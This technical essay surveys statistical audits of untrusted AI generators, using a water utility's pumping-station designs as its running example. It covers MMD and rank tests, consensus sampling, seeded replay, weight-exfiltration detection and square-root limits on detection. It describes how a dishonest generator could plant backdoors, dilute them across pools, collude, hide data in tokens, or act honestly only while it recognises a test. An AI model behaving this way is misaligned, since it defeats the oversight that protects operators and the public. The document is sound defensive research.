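Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two distributions using a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items. Let x and x′ be independent outputs of one generator, and y and y′ independent outputs of the other. With kernel k,

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

If the generators are the same, two outputs from different generators are on average as similar as two outputs from the same one, so the MMD is zero. If outputs from different generators are less similar than that, it is positive. (Some authors use this name for the square root.)

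*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this measure to check whether companies that sell access to a language model are running the model they advertise. A company can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its internal numbers less precisely. The paper's kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token (a word or part of a word). For example, "open the main valve" and "close the main valve" match in three of four positions.

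A kernel that only recognises identical texts would eventually detect any difference, but a small sample of long texts may contain no duplicates at all. The position-matching kernel gets some information from every pair of texts. In exchange, it is blind to some differences. For this kernel, the MMD equals

Σ over positions i and tokens v of (P(token i is v) − Q(token i is v))².

This MMD therefore depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens appear together. Gao and colleagues prove that, as a result, two different distributions can have an MMD of zero.

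Designs with two settings, a port and a password, are enough to construct such a pair. Half the reference generator's designs have both a port and a password, and half have neither. Half the biased generator's designs have a port and no password, and half have a password and no port. Under both generators, a port appears in half the designs and so does a password, so each setting's frequency matches and the MMD is zero. But half the biased generator's designs have a port that is open to anyone, and none of the reference generator's do.

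### Results on commercial models

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on models they had altered themselves. The alterations were three levels of quantisation and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. They asked each model to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected an average of ten continuations per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the median sensitivity was 77.4 per cent. They set that rate by repeatedly sampling the original model, and found the same trends when they used permutation instead.

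Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B every time, but an 8-bit version of the same model only 8 per cent of the time, hardly more often than it would flag the original. It nearly always detected a completely different model.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, in the summer of 2024. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and half-precision versions of the weights Meta had published. Eleven did. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The endpoints of Together AI, which Liang co-founded, all passed, and the paper discloses his connection to the company. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the test could not show why an endpoint differed.

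*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results with the same kernel. Sensitivity stayed below 20 per cent for quantised versions of three smaller models, including Llama-3 8B, for which Gao and colleagues had reported 79 per cent with 8-bit quantisation. Cai and colleagues used permutation to set the false-alarm rate, which can reduce sensitivity, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

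They also tried mixing outputs from the original model and a quantised one. On two larger models, the test failed when the quantised model supplied 20 per cent of the outputs, flagging the mixture about as often as it would an honest provider.

Mixing is so effective because MMD sums the squares of the differences in frequency. If a share q of the output comes from another source, each difference is multiplied by q, and the sum of the squares is multiplied by q². MMD therefore falls to a twenty-fifth of its original value at 20 per cent, and to a ten-thousandth at 1 per cent, the share that one planted design has in a pool of 100. The company would need roughly 10,000 times as many samples to detect a generator that planted one design in 100 as to detect one that planted every design.

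### Ranking one answer among many

A rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per request from the model under test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares that answer with 100 answers from the reference model. The test scores every answer and records where the tested answer ranks among the reference answers. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from 100 different requests should be spread evenly, apart from chance variation. A standard statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread.

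The score is based on how predictable each token of the answer is under the reference model, so the auditor needs that model's output probabilities. Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with MMD at the same number of queries, averaging sensitivity over all substitution rates from 0 to 100 per cent. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 39 per cent and MMD 21 per cent. For a 4-bit Llama model, the averages were 64 and 63 per cent. Neither test worked on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

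For one commercial service, the rank test also avoided false alarms caused by a formatting difference. MMD flagged the service every time because the service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the service only 21 per cent of the time.

The water company can use the same procedure with a different score. For example, it can rank the cheapest design in an untrusted pool against the cheapest design from each of 100 reference pools. This test doesn't need output probabilities, but it can detect a port only if designs with ports tend to have unusual costs. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against an opponent who knows how it works. Such an opponent could choose to plant only designs with ordinary scores.

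### Questions with few possible answers

A more recent approach needs fewer samples because it makes N small. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Niu and colleagues (2026) test resellers of language models with five questions that ask the model to pick one item, such as a number, letter or colour, from a list. Models differ in which items they tend to pick. The auditor asks each question 50 times and uses Pearson's chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model.

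This produces five p-values, which the researchers combine, giving most weight to the smallest. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have p-values of 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. Across all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another, the average p-value was below 0.005. For honest resellers it was about 0.5 to 0.6. An audit of 250 questions cost less than five cents for the four models they priced.

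The test is also highly sensitive to changes in settings. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the researchers made large changes to its instructions, such as telling it to prefer the last option, even though the model was the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 per cent of audits after minor changes.

These questions identify a model by its habits, which is a different task from detecting bias in its proposals. A generator could pick numbers and colours exactly as the reference generator does and still put a port into every pumping station. The company could instead sort the designs themselves by features such as pump type or sensor supplier, then apply the chi-squared test to the counts.

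The comparison would have to allow for the number of features tested. With 20 independent features and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, an honest generator would fail at least one test 64 per cent of the time. Setting the rate at 0.25 per cent per feature keeps the overall rate below 5 per cent, but makes each test less sensitive.

### Testing after every order

A company that orders new pools every month may want to test the generator each time. If it repeats an ordinary test as data accumulate and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it will flag an honest generator far more than 5 per cent of the time. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by working like a series of bets.

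The test starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates some aspect of each answer, such as how offensive it is, from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier rounds, bets on how the two scores will differ. If the scores are b and b′, the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε,

where ε is the tolerance, the size of difference that the auditor is willing to ignore.

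With ε = 0 and identical models, this factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, so the auditor can check after every round, raise the alarm at 20, and keep the false-alarm rate within that limit. If the models differ and each bet earns 10 per cent, the wealth reaches 20 after 32 rounds.

With a positive tolerance ε, the null hypothesis is that the average output of every permitted network differs by at most ε between the two models. The average factor is then at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the same guarantee holds.

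Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three language models in stages and, with ε = 0, tested for changes in offensive language. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the smallest alteration almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 samples. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent for all three unaltered models.

A tolerance would let the company ignore small innocent differences between generators. But like a limit on total variation distance, it could also let a very rare backdoor become thousands of times as likely.

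### Matching the statistic to the selection rule

None of these five studies tested a deliberately biased pool. They tested for altered or replaced models. Altering or replacing a model usually changes many outputs slightly, whereas a generator that plants one design in a pool leaves the other 99 unchanged. The studies' sensitivities therefore can't be applied to the pumping station. The company also has to choose a statistic that measures the changes that matter under its own selection rule.

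If the choice from each pool is random, the company only needs to compare how often each kind of design appears, because a target's chance of being chosen equals its average share of the pool. It can make this comparison across all the pools, as long as it swaps whole pools when it sets the false-alarm rate.

If the company takes the cheapest design, it should compare the winners from the two generators' pools. A planted design that always wins makes up only 1 per cent of the options but all the winners. With a million kinds of design, comparing winners raises the difference between the generators from one percentage point to nearly 100. It also cuts the worst-case sample size from about 100,000 pools to about 10,000, or about 1,000 if the company knows how often each kind wins in honest pools.

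Comparing winners can also reveal a bias that the full set of designs doesn't contain. In the earlier example of eight pools for eight stations, the generator wrote 800 honest designs and arranged them so that a port design won in seven of the pools. A test that mixes all 800 designs detects no bias. But if the company already suspects a bias toward ports, it can count the winners that have one. Eight honest pools would produce seven or more port winners about once in 300,000 tries.

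If the company uses a quality threshold, it can calculate the share of qualifying designs in each pool that have a port, and compare the average share between the generators. The share is 1 if the only qualifying design has a port, and 0.1 if one of ten does. Each share is the probability that the company would install a port from that pool, so the shares provide more information than a single random draw per pool.

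## Comparing output probabilities and replaying the generator

A two-sample test uses only the designs that the generators write. A company that can run the generators on its own computers can also compare how likely each one was to write the same design. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The company can also rerun a generator with the same random numbers and check whether it produces the same output.

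### Consensus sampling

Suppose the water company has three generators from different developers and believes that at least two are honest, but doesn't know which ones. If one is dishonest and the company picks a generator at random, the dishonest one writes the design one time in three. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes accepting a design only if several generators could easily have written it.

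The company chooses the number of generators k, the number s that it assumes to be honest, and the maximum number of rounds R. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the k generators at random, and that generator writes a design.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k generators gives to this design.
3. It accepts the design with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

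If the algorithm rejects the design, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it delivers nothing.

When k = 3 and s = 2, the algorithm's chance of accepting a design is the average of the two smallest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If one generator gives a design a probability of 0.02 and the other two give it 0.0001 each, the averages are 0.0001 and 0.0067, so the algorithm accepts the design about 1.5 per cent of the time. If the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.009 and 0.008, the averages are 0.0085 and 0.009, and it accepts the design about 94 per cent of the time. Real probabilities of whole programs are far smaller, but the acceptance rate depends only on their ratios.

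The first design may be a good idea that only one generator had. Kalai and colleagues accept losing such ideas, because the lone "genius" could also be malicious. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised. It looked like the most elegant option but turned out years later to contain an NSA backdoor.

### The limit on a dishonest generator's influence

Write f(x) for the average of all k probabilities of a design x, and g(x) for the average of the s smallest. In a single round, the algorithm draws x with probability f(x) and accepts it with probability g(x)/f(x), so it delivers x with probability

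f(x) × g(x)/f(x) = g(x).

A dishonest generator can write x as often as it likes, but the acceptance step cancels the increase. Over R rounds, the algorithm delivers x with probability at most R × g(x). The s smallest numbers can't average more than any other s of them, including those of the s generators that are least likely to produce the target set T. Adding up over all the designs in T gives

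P(T) ≤ R × (average probability of T under the safest s generators).

Selection power is therefore at most log₂ R bits relative to the average honest generator. If honest generators write the backdoor once in a million designs and R is 16, the algorithm delivers the backdoor at most 16 times in a million, even if the third generator always writes it. The company doesn't need to know the target set or which generator is dishonest.

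R also limits how much information a dishonest generator can hide in the output. Kalai and colleagues prove this by describing another procedure with exactly the same results. The honest generators write R designs. The dishonest ones see these designs and choose a number from 1 to R + 1. The procedure then outputs the design in that position, or nothing if the number is R + 1.

We can see why the results are the same by going through the R designs in order and accepting each with a probability equal to the sum of its s smallest probabilities divided by the sum of its s honest ones. This ratio never exceeds 1. An honest generator picked at random writes x with a probability equal to the average of the honest probabilities, and multiplying that average by the ratio gives g(x) again. The dishonest generators influence the result only through the number they name, so they can convey at most log₂(R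 + 1) bits, or 4.1 bits when R is 16. Their position is much like that of the AI that had to choose among the random survivors of a hash function or refuse to answer.

These limits apply to a single request, and the bits add up over several. They also assume that the probabilities are the ones the generators actually use, so the company should compute them from the models itself instead of asking the developers for them. Finally, s of the generators must be honest. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, which here means two of the three. The algorithm protects less against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, because some of them work on many models at once.

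### Abstention and overlap

In each round, the algorithm accepts a design with probability Z, the sum of g(x) over all designs. It therefore abstains in all R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Z is small if honest generators rarely give similar probabilities to the same design.

The overlap of two generators is the sum, over all designs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It equals 1 minus their total variation distance. With k = 3 and s = 2, a dishonest generator can reduce Z to half the honest generators' overlap, but no further, by giving zero probability to everything they write. If that overlap is 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, and the algorithm abstains at most 35 per cent of the time with ten rounds and at most 1 per cent with 44.

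The company could also run the algorithm until it accepts something. The algorithm then delivers x with probability g(x)/Z, so a target is at most 1/Z times as likely as under the average honest generator. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always delivers can guarantee a smaller factor. For an overlap of 0.5, Z is at least a quarter, so the factor is at most 4, or 2 bits.

This cap becomes useless if the generators submit whole pools and the algorithm compares the probabilities of pools. Suppose two honest generators write designs independently, with probabilities P₁(x) and P₂(x) and overlap v. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap of their pools is at most the sum, over all possible pools, of the square root of the two pools' probabilities multiplied together. The probability of a pool is the product of the probabilities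 of its n designs. The sum therefore splits into n equal factors and comes to cⁿ, where

c = Σ √(P₁(x) × P₂(x)).

For each design, the product under the root is also the smaller probability times the larger one. The smaller ones add up to v, and the larger ones to 2 − v, because together they make 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, c² is at most v(2 − v), and therefore

overlap of pools ≤ (v(2 − v))ⁿᐟ².

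With v = 0.5 and n = 100, the pools overlap by at most 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. The guaranteed cap rises from 2 bits to at least 21.8, more than enough for a generator to make the one-in-a-million backdoor certain.

For v = 0.9, the formula gives an upper limit of 60 per cent on the overlap, but the true overlap can be much lower. If each generator produces one design in ten that the other would never produce, and both produce the rest with the same probabilities, their pools overlap by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one part in 38,000.

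The company should therefore apply the algorithm to one design at a time and fill the pool with the designs it accepts. With an overlap of 0.5, a random draw from that pool stays within the 2-bit cap, but choosing the cheapest design in the pool can again add as many as 6.6 bits.

A long design is itself a sequence of thousands of tokens, so its overlap can shrink in the same way. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They cite experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, whose copyright-protection method inspired the algorithm. In those experiments, even models trained by identical methods overlapped very little. Overlap may shrink more slowly within a design than across independent designs, because a good model tends to continue the punctuation style used in the first half of a text, even if it would normally use another. Still, two honest generators that name their variables differently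 could write equivalent control programs and have almost no overlap.

Overlap is much greater for short, tightly specified answers, so the company could use the algorithm to choose the type of pump or the sensor supplier, for example, and leave the code to someone else. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that a small model, probably too weak to hide anything, could write the final text using short hints from the large ones. Multiplying every acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1, would make abstention much rarer but add L bits to the cap.

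### Experiments and a variant that never abstains

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random 64-bit strings. One honest source was uniform, and the other gave each bit a 52 per cent chance of being 1. The dishonest source fixed up to 16 bits in secret positions to spell a message. In 20,000 trials per setting, the algorithm suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones. This fits the risk bound, because an honest string contains a given one-bit message about half the time.

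In the other experiment, the image generator Janus-Pro-7B drew pictures for 30 prompts, such as a horse running through a meadow. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator. The third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Viewers couldn't see the number, but a decoder could recover it every time. Picking a source at random would deliver a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never delivered one, although with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round and on none with four.

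The experiment was an easy case, as the paper says. The dishonest source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and all others zero, and the two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Z is therefore one half, and the algorithm should abstain 50 per cent of the time with one round and 6 per cent with four. The results fit these rates, which confirms the arithmetic, but the experiment does not measure how much different honest models overlap.

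*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often. It also argues that dishonest generators can collude by giving good designs very low probabilities, which makes the algorithm accept good designs less often than bad ones. It proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always delivers a design. The variant records every design it rejects. After R rejections, it shortlists the s designs that came closest to acceptance, adds up the k − s largest probabilities for each, and delivers the design with the highest total.

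The paper tested both methods on probability distributions built from the outputs of three Qwen models. It simulated the dishonest models by altering these distributions. The table gives averages over all settings, and the last column is 100 per cent minus the other two.

| Setting | Method | Answer from an honest model | Abstained | Answer from a dishonest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest minority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
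| Dishonest minority | Variant | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Collusion | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Collusion | Variant | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The paper counts an abstention by the original as a failure, and so concludes that the variant is about five times as safe. For the pumping station, where the old software may still work, delivering nothing is usually better than delivering a backdoor. By that standard the original did better, because the variant delivered a dishonest model's answer about twice as often. The criticism about collusion is still serious, because when the dishonest models colluded, they wrote more than nine in ten of the answers the original delivered.

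The variant's risk bound is also weaker than it looks. The bound is R times the average honest risk, plus (1 − Z)ᴿ times the chance that the shortlist step delivers something unsafe. This second term is small only if Z × R is large. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats it as negligible because Z is above zero, but if Z is one in a million and R is 1,000, the variant uses the shortlist 99.9 per cent of the time.

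The shortlist can also lead the variant to deliver the wrong design. Suppose R is 2 and the algorithm has drawn and rejected the two designs from the worked example. Both are on the shortlist, and with k = 3 and s = 2 the variant compares only their largest probabilities, 0.02 and 0.01, so it delivers the design that a single generator favoured. With more rounds, designs with broader support would usually displace that design from the shortlist.

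### Replay with a committed seed

Consensus sampling needs honest generators that resemble one another, whereas replay compares a generator with a trusted copy of itself. The company fixes a random seed before the generator starts. Afterwards, the copy runs on a separate computer and computes what the generator should have written for that request and seed.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. One common sampling method adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers and therefore the token, so an honest generator can in principle submit only one pool. If each place in the pool has its own seed, a generator can't write 800 designs and submit the 100 with a port, because the replay for most places would give a different design. Two-sample tests constrain the generator much less, since a great many pools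 are statistically consistent with the same distribution.

In practice, replays don't match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many requests a server is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the token with the highest score, and produced 80 different answers.

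The Token-DiFR method measures how far each token departs from the replay. The trusted copy processes the text that the generator submitted and computes, at each position, which token the seed would produce after the submitted tokens before it. If the copy generated the text again instead, one different token could change everything after it. Processing submitted text is also often three to five times as fast as generating it.

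The score for each token the generator wrote is the highest total at that position minus that token's total. Suppose the trusted copy computes 9.42 for "open" and 9.41 for "close". If the generator wrote "open", the score is zero. If it wrote "close", the score is 0.01, a gap that rounding could easily produce. If it wrote "port", with a total of 6.2, the score is 3.22, and rounding is very unlikely to be the cause. The verifier caps each score so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average, then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set on honest runs.

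In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original, giving the altered model's batch the higher score in more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, it also detected a wrong seed and a small change in the sampling settings within a few thousand tokens. The same small change was harder to detect in a larger Qwen model when honest runs came from two types of graphics processor, because the honest scores then varied more.

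Replay is especially useful against a generator that replaces one design in 100. The other 99 designs can dilute the evidence in a two-sample test, but in a replay the replaced design gets high scores on its own. A company that can't replay every design can check a random sample. If one design in 100 differs from what the seed should produce, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that differs.

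Neither of the two other ways to check a computation suits this purpose well. A zero-knowledge proof lets a server prove that it ran the model correctly, but one recent system needs about 44 minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. A server can also send a compressed record of the model's internal activity, which reveals the use of a 4-bit model after two tokens. That record shows that the model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text, so it can't show how the server chose the designs.

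### From altered tokens to hidden data

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to detect theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It considers a compromised server that hides the weights in its ordinary answers. A gateway logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server replays a random selection.

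The verifier estimates how likely it is that rounding would have led an honest server to each token. It calls a token safe if this likelihood is above a threshold. Below the threshold, a token is suspicious if it is among the model's highest-scoring candidates, and dangerous if it isn't. Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position and take the base-2 logarithm. This gives an upper limit on how many bits an undetected server could hide there, without guessing what an attacker would do. The same counting argument caps the influence of an oracle that picks from a fixed list.

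They tested the method on 500 prompts with four models. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5 per cent of the output could carry hidden information, which would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives "< 10⁻²", or one in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. If these are rates per token, honest answers of 500 tokens would average five false positives each at the higher rate and one per 20 answers at the lower rate.

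The method works only if the verification server runs the right code, the logs are complete, and nobody can predict which answers will be checked. The server that generates the answers must also have no influence over the seed. If it could try many seeds and select one, like the standards body that searched for a convenient elliptic curve, the replay would still match perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the key that generates the random numbers in a separate trusted system. In the strictest version, that system releases the numbers for each token only after the generating server has committed to the previous token.

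### A sequential test with lasting false-alarm control

A company that checks every order will eventually see some mismatches, even from an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines the evidence from successive answers and limits the probability that an honest server ever triggers an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

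Checking only whether an answer contains a mismatch is nearly useless, because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contain one. The test therefore also uses the gap between the two highest totals at each position, which measures how clear the prescribed choice was. It runs seven yes-or-no checks on each answer, each for a mismatch at a position where the gap was at least a certain size, and that size increases from one check to the next.

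The researchers used 125 honest answers to set the seven sizes and another 125 to estimate how often honest answers give a "yes" to each question. They then took a cautious upper limit for each rate. The probability that any of the seven limits is too low is at most 0.5 per cent.

After that, the test accumulates evidence by betting, as Richter and colleagues' method does, with a separate total for each question that starts at 1. Suppose honest answers give a "yes" to one question at most 10 per cent of the time. With the largest bet that the test allows, a "yes" multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a "no" halves it. For an honest server, the average factor is at most

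0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. The test averages the evidence from the seven questions and raises the alarm at 200, which an honest server has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching. Adding the 0.5 per cent for a faulty limit gives an overall false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent. If every answer gave a "yes" to the question in the example, five answers at the largest bet would be enough for an alarm. The real test is usually slower because it chooses each bet from the answers it has already seen.

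The researchers resampled their data into 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each of four models. In the main experiment, the server didn't know the seed. The test detected the hidden data in every stream that contained it and raised no false alarms.

| Model | Honest tokens that don't match | Honest answers with a mismatch | Median answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 |
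| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 |

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned Rinberg and colleagues' classification into an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off in every honest stream and in none of the streams with hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine tokens over time, so this was not a test of a rule they had recommended. The false alarms are unsurprising because a stream of 250 answers contains at least 50,000 tokens, and even one false positive in 10,000 would produce about five per stream.

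The sequential test was less reliable when the server knew the seed and hid less data. For Qwen3-32B, it detected every stream with 0.026 bits of hidden data per token, but only 6 per cent of those with 0.010. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none of the streams within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of that model have more mismatches that rounding cannot easily explain, so deviations are harder to detect.

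According to the paper, such low rates could slow the theft of a whole model but wouldn't prevent the theft of small secrets. Influencing a pool is more like stealing a small secret. At 0.03 bits per token, a program of 5,000 tokens could carry 150 bits, while making the one-in-a-million backdoor certain takes only 19.9 bits of selection power. A server might still be unable to write a backdoor this way, because a program with a backdoor may need tokens that the replay would clearly reject. But a rate too low to threaten a model's weights could still affect a choice between designs.

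The 1 per cent limit also depends on conditions staying the same. If the company orders a different type of design or updates the server's software, honest answers may produce more mismatches, and the company has to recalibrate the test. Independent replications would be useful, since Keri Warr of Anthropic is a coauthor of all three replay papers.

### A bias in the model itself

Replay shows whether a server sampled from the model as it should have, but not whether the model is biased. The copy used for replay is trusted only to run the model faithfully, so if training has made the model put a port into every design, the copy will produce the same ports and every token will match. Rinberg and colleagues likewise say that their scheme gives no protection against a model that reveals its own weights as "intended behavior".

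The same applies if the model selects the designs itself. It might draft many designs in its written reasoning and submit only those with a port. The replay would match, but if the log includes the reasoning, an inspector could see the discarded drafts and count how many of all the drafts had ports.

Once the company knows that the server is sampling properly, it can investigate the model without relying on what the server sends. It can draw as many designs from the trusted copy as its resources allow and compare them with a reference generator's designs in a two-sample test. It can also use the copy as one of the generators in consensus sampling, which limits the effect of a bias in the model's weights as long as enough of the other generators don't have the same bias.

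## Biases that statistical tests miss

Suppose the water company can compare the untrusted generator with a perfect reference generator, so any real difference between their outputs is a bias. The company can still miss a bias that is very small, affects only a few requests, or has a pattern that depends on a secret key. The generator can also exert influence through harmless designs if the company trains another AI system on them.

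### Small biases

A test can flag an honest generator, with probability α, or miss a biased one, with probability β. Flagging generators at random, without looking at any designs, gives α + β = 1, so a useful test has to bring the sum well below 1. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, start from the standard result that the best possible test achieves

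α + β = 1 − V,

where V is the total variation distance between what an honest generator and a biased one would show the tester. V is awkward to calculate for a large sample, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence of n independent designs is simply n × D, where D is the divergence for one design. With D in nats, Pinsker's inequality then gives

α + β ≥ 1 − √(nD/2).

If nD is 0.02, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so even the best test does little better than random flagging. Once nD reaches 2, the right-hand side is zero or less and the inequality is no help. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives alongside Pinsker's, still works there:

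α + β ≥ 1 − √(1 − e^(−nD)).

According to this formula, a company that wants both error rates at 5 per cent or below needs enough designs to bring nD to at least 1.66.

Suppose the target is a certain make of valve, which appears in 1 per cent of honest designs. A batch of 10,000 honest designs contains 100 of these valves on average, with a standard deviation of about ten, so a generator that adds ten more stays within one standard deviation. If a design is chosen at random, the chance that it contains the valve rises from 1 to 1.1 per cent, a gain of 0.14 bits. Here nD is about 0.5, so the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 0.5. A simple count of valves, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would detect this generator only about a quarter of the time. To get both error rates down to 5 per cent, the company would need at least 34,000 designs according to the formula,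 and about 110,000 if it just counts valves. These figures assume that the company already suspects the valve.

The table shows how this budget of undetectable bias changes with the number of designs.

| Designs inspected | Average number of valves in honest designs | Extra valves within one standard deviation | Selection power under random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.14 bits |
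| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.014 bits |

With 100 times as many designs, the generator can hide ten times as many extra valves, but its gain per choice falls to about a tenth. This is because D is roughly proportional to the square of the increase in the valve's share. If the increase is half as large, the company needs four times as many designs to detect it.

The budget is larger for rare targets. Suppose the company inspects 10,000 designs and recognises every backdoor it sees. A generator that plants the one-in-a-million backdoor in one of every 14,400 designs has an even chance of passing. The backdoor is then 69 times as likely as it should be, a gain of 6.1 bits.

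The generator's influence is also larger if the company divides the 10,000 designs into 100 pools and takes the cheapest design from each. If the generator puts its ten extra valves into ten different pools and makes those designs the cheapest, the company installs the valve about 11 times in 100 instead of once, a gain of 3.4 bits. The company can detect this by comparing winners, because 100 winners from an honest generator would almost never include 11 with the valve.

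### The square-root law

The same pattern appears in research on hidden communication. Bash and colleagues consider a sender, Alice, who hides a weak radio signal to Bob in background noise while a warden, Willie, listens for any transmission. If Alice and Bob share a long enough secret and she knows the minimum noise level at Willie's receiver, she can send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel, and Willie's best test will do little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either Willie eventually detects her with near certainty or Bob can't read the message reliably.

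*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) presents a version for steganography, the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking file. The sender alters m of the file's n independent random bits, which changes how often they equal 1. A detector can become as accurate as anyone likes if m grows faster than √n, but every detector eventually fails if m grows more slowly. The company's problem is almost the same, with designs in place of bits and a valve in place of a 1.

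The law also closely matched the results of tests on real files. For *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues hid messages of various lengths in digital images by three methods and tried to find them with four detectors.

Under the law, the generator's undetectable influence over any single choice shrinks towards zero as the company inspects more designs, but its total influence grows. If the company installs every design it inspects, the generator can get ten extra valves undetected into 10,000 stations and 100 into a million. That may be tolerable for a valve, but not for a flaw that does great damage at a single station.

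More data therefore helps, but slowly. A cap of 1 bit per choice doesn't prevent these biases, because it would allow the generator to double the valve's share. Replay with a committed seed can expose a server that adds the valves, but not a model that is biased toward them.

### Biases on rare requests

A generator can also behave honestly except on a few important requests. Suppose the company orders designs for 10,000 stations, and the generator includes a port in every design for five of them. Honest designs for all the stations would contain 1,250 ports on average, with a standard deviation of 33. The five rigged requests add only about four ports, which raises the average chance of a port by 0.005 bits. But at each of those five stations, the generator gains 3 bits.

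If the company audits a random selection of a requests out of N, and the generator has rigged d of them, the chance that the audit includes at least one rigged request is approximately

1 − (1 − a/N)ᵈ.

The table gives this chance for N = 10,000.

| Rigged requests | 100 audited | 1,000 audited | 5,000 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | almost 100% |

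If only one request is rigged, the company has to audit 95 per cent of all requests to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. With five rigged requests, it still has to audit about 45 per cent to have the same chance of including at least one.

Including a rigged request is also not enough, because an honest generator could also put a port in one design, so the company has to send the same request several times. An honest generator would put a port in five designs in a row only about once in 33,000 tries, so a few repeats are enough to detect an obvious bias like this one. But the repeats help only if the generator can't distinguish them from the original order, because an AI system that recognises a test can write honest designs until the test is over.

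The company can improve its chances of catching a bias by auditing the requests where a flaw would do the most damage, such as those for the stations that supply hospitals. This works as long as the bias affects the requests that the company considers most important. Replaying every request would also expose a server that cheats on only five of them, but it would still miss a biased model.

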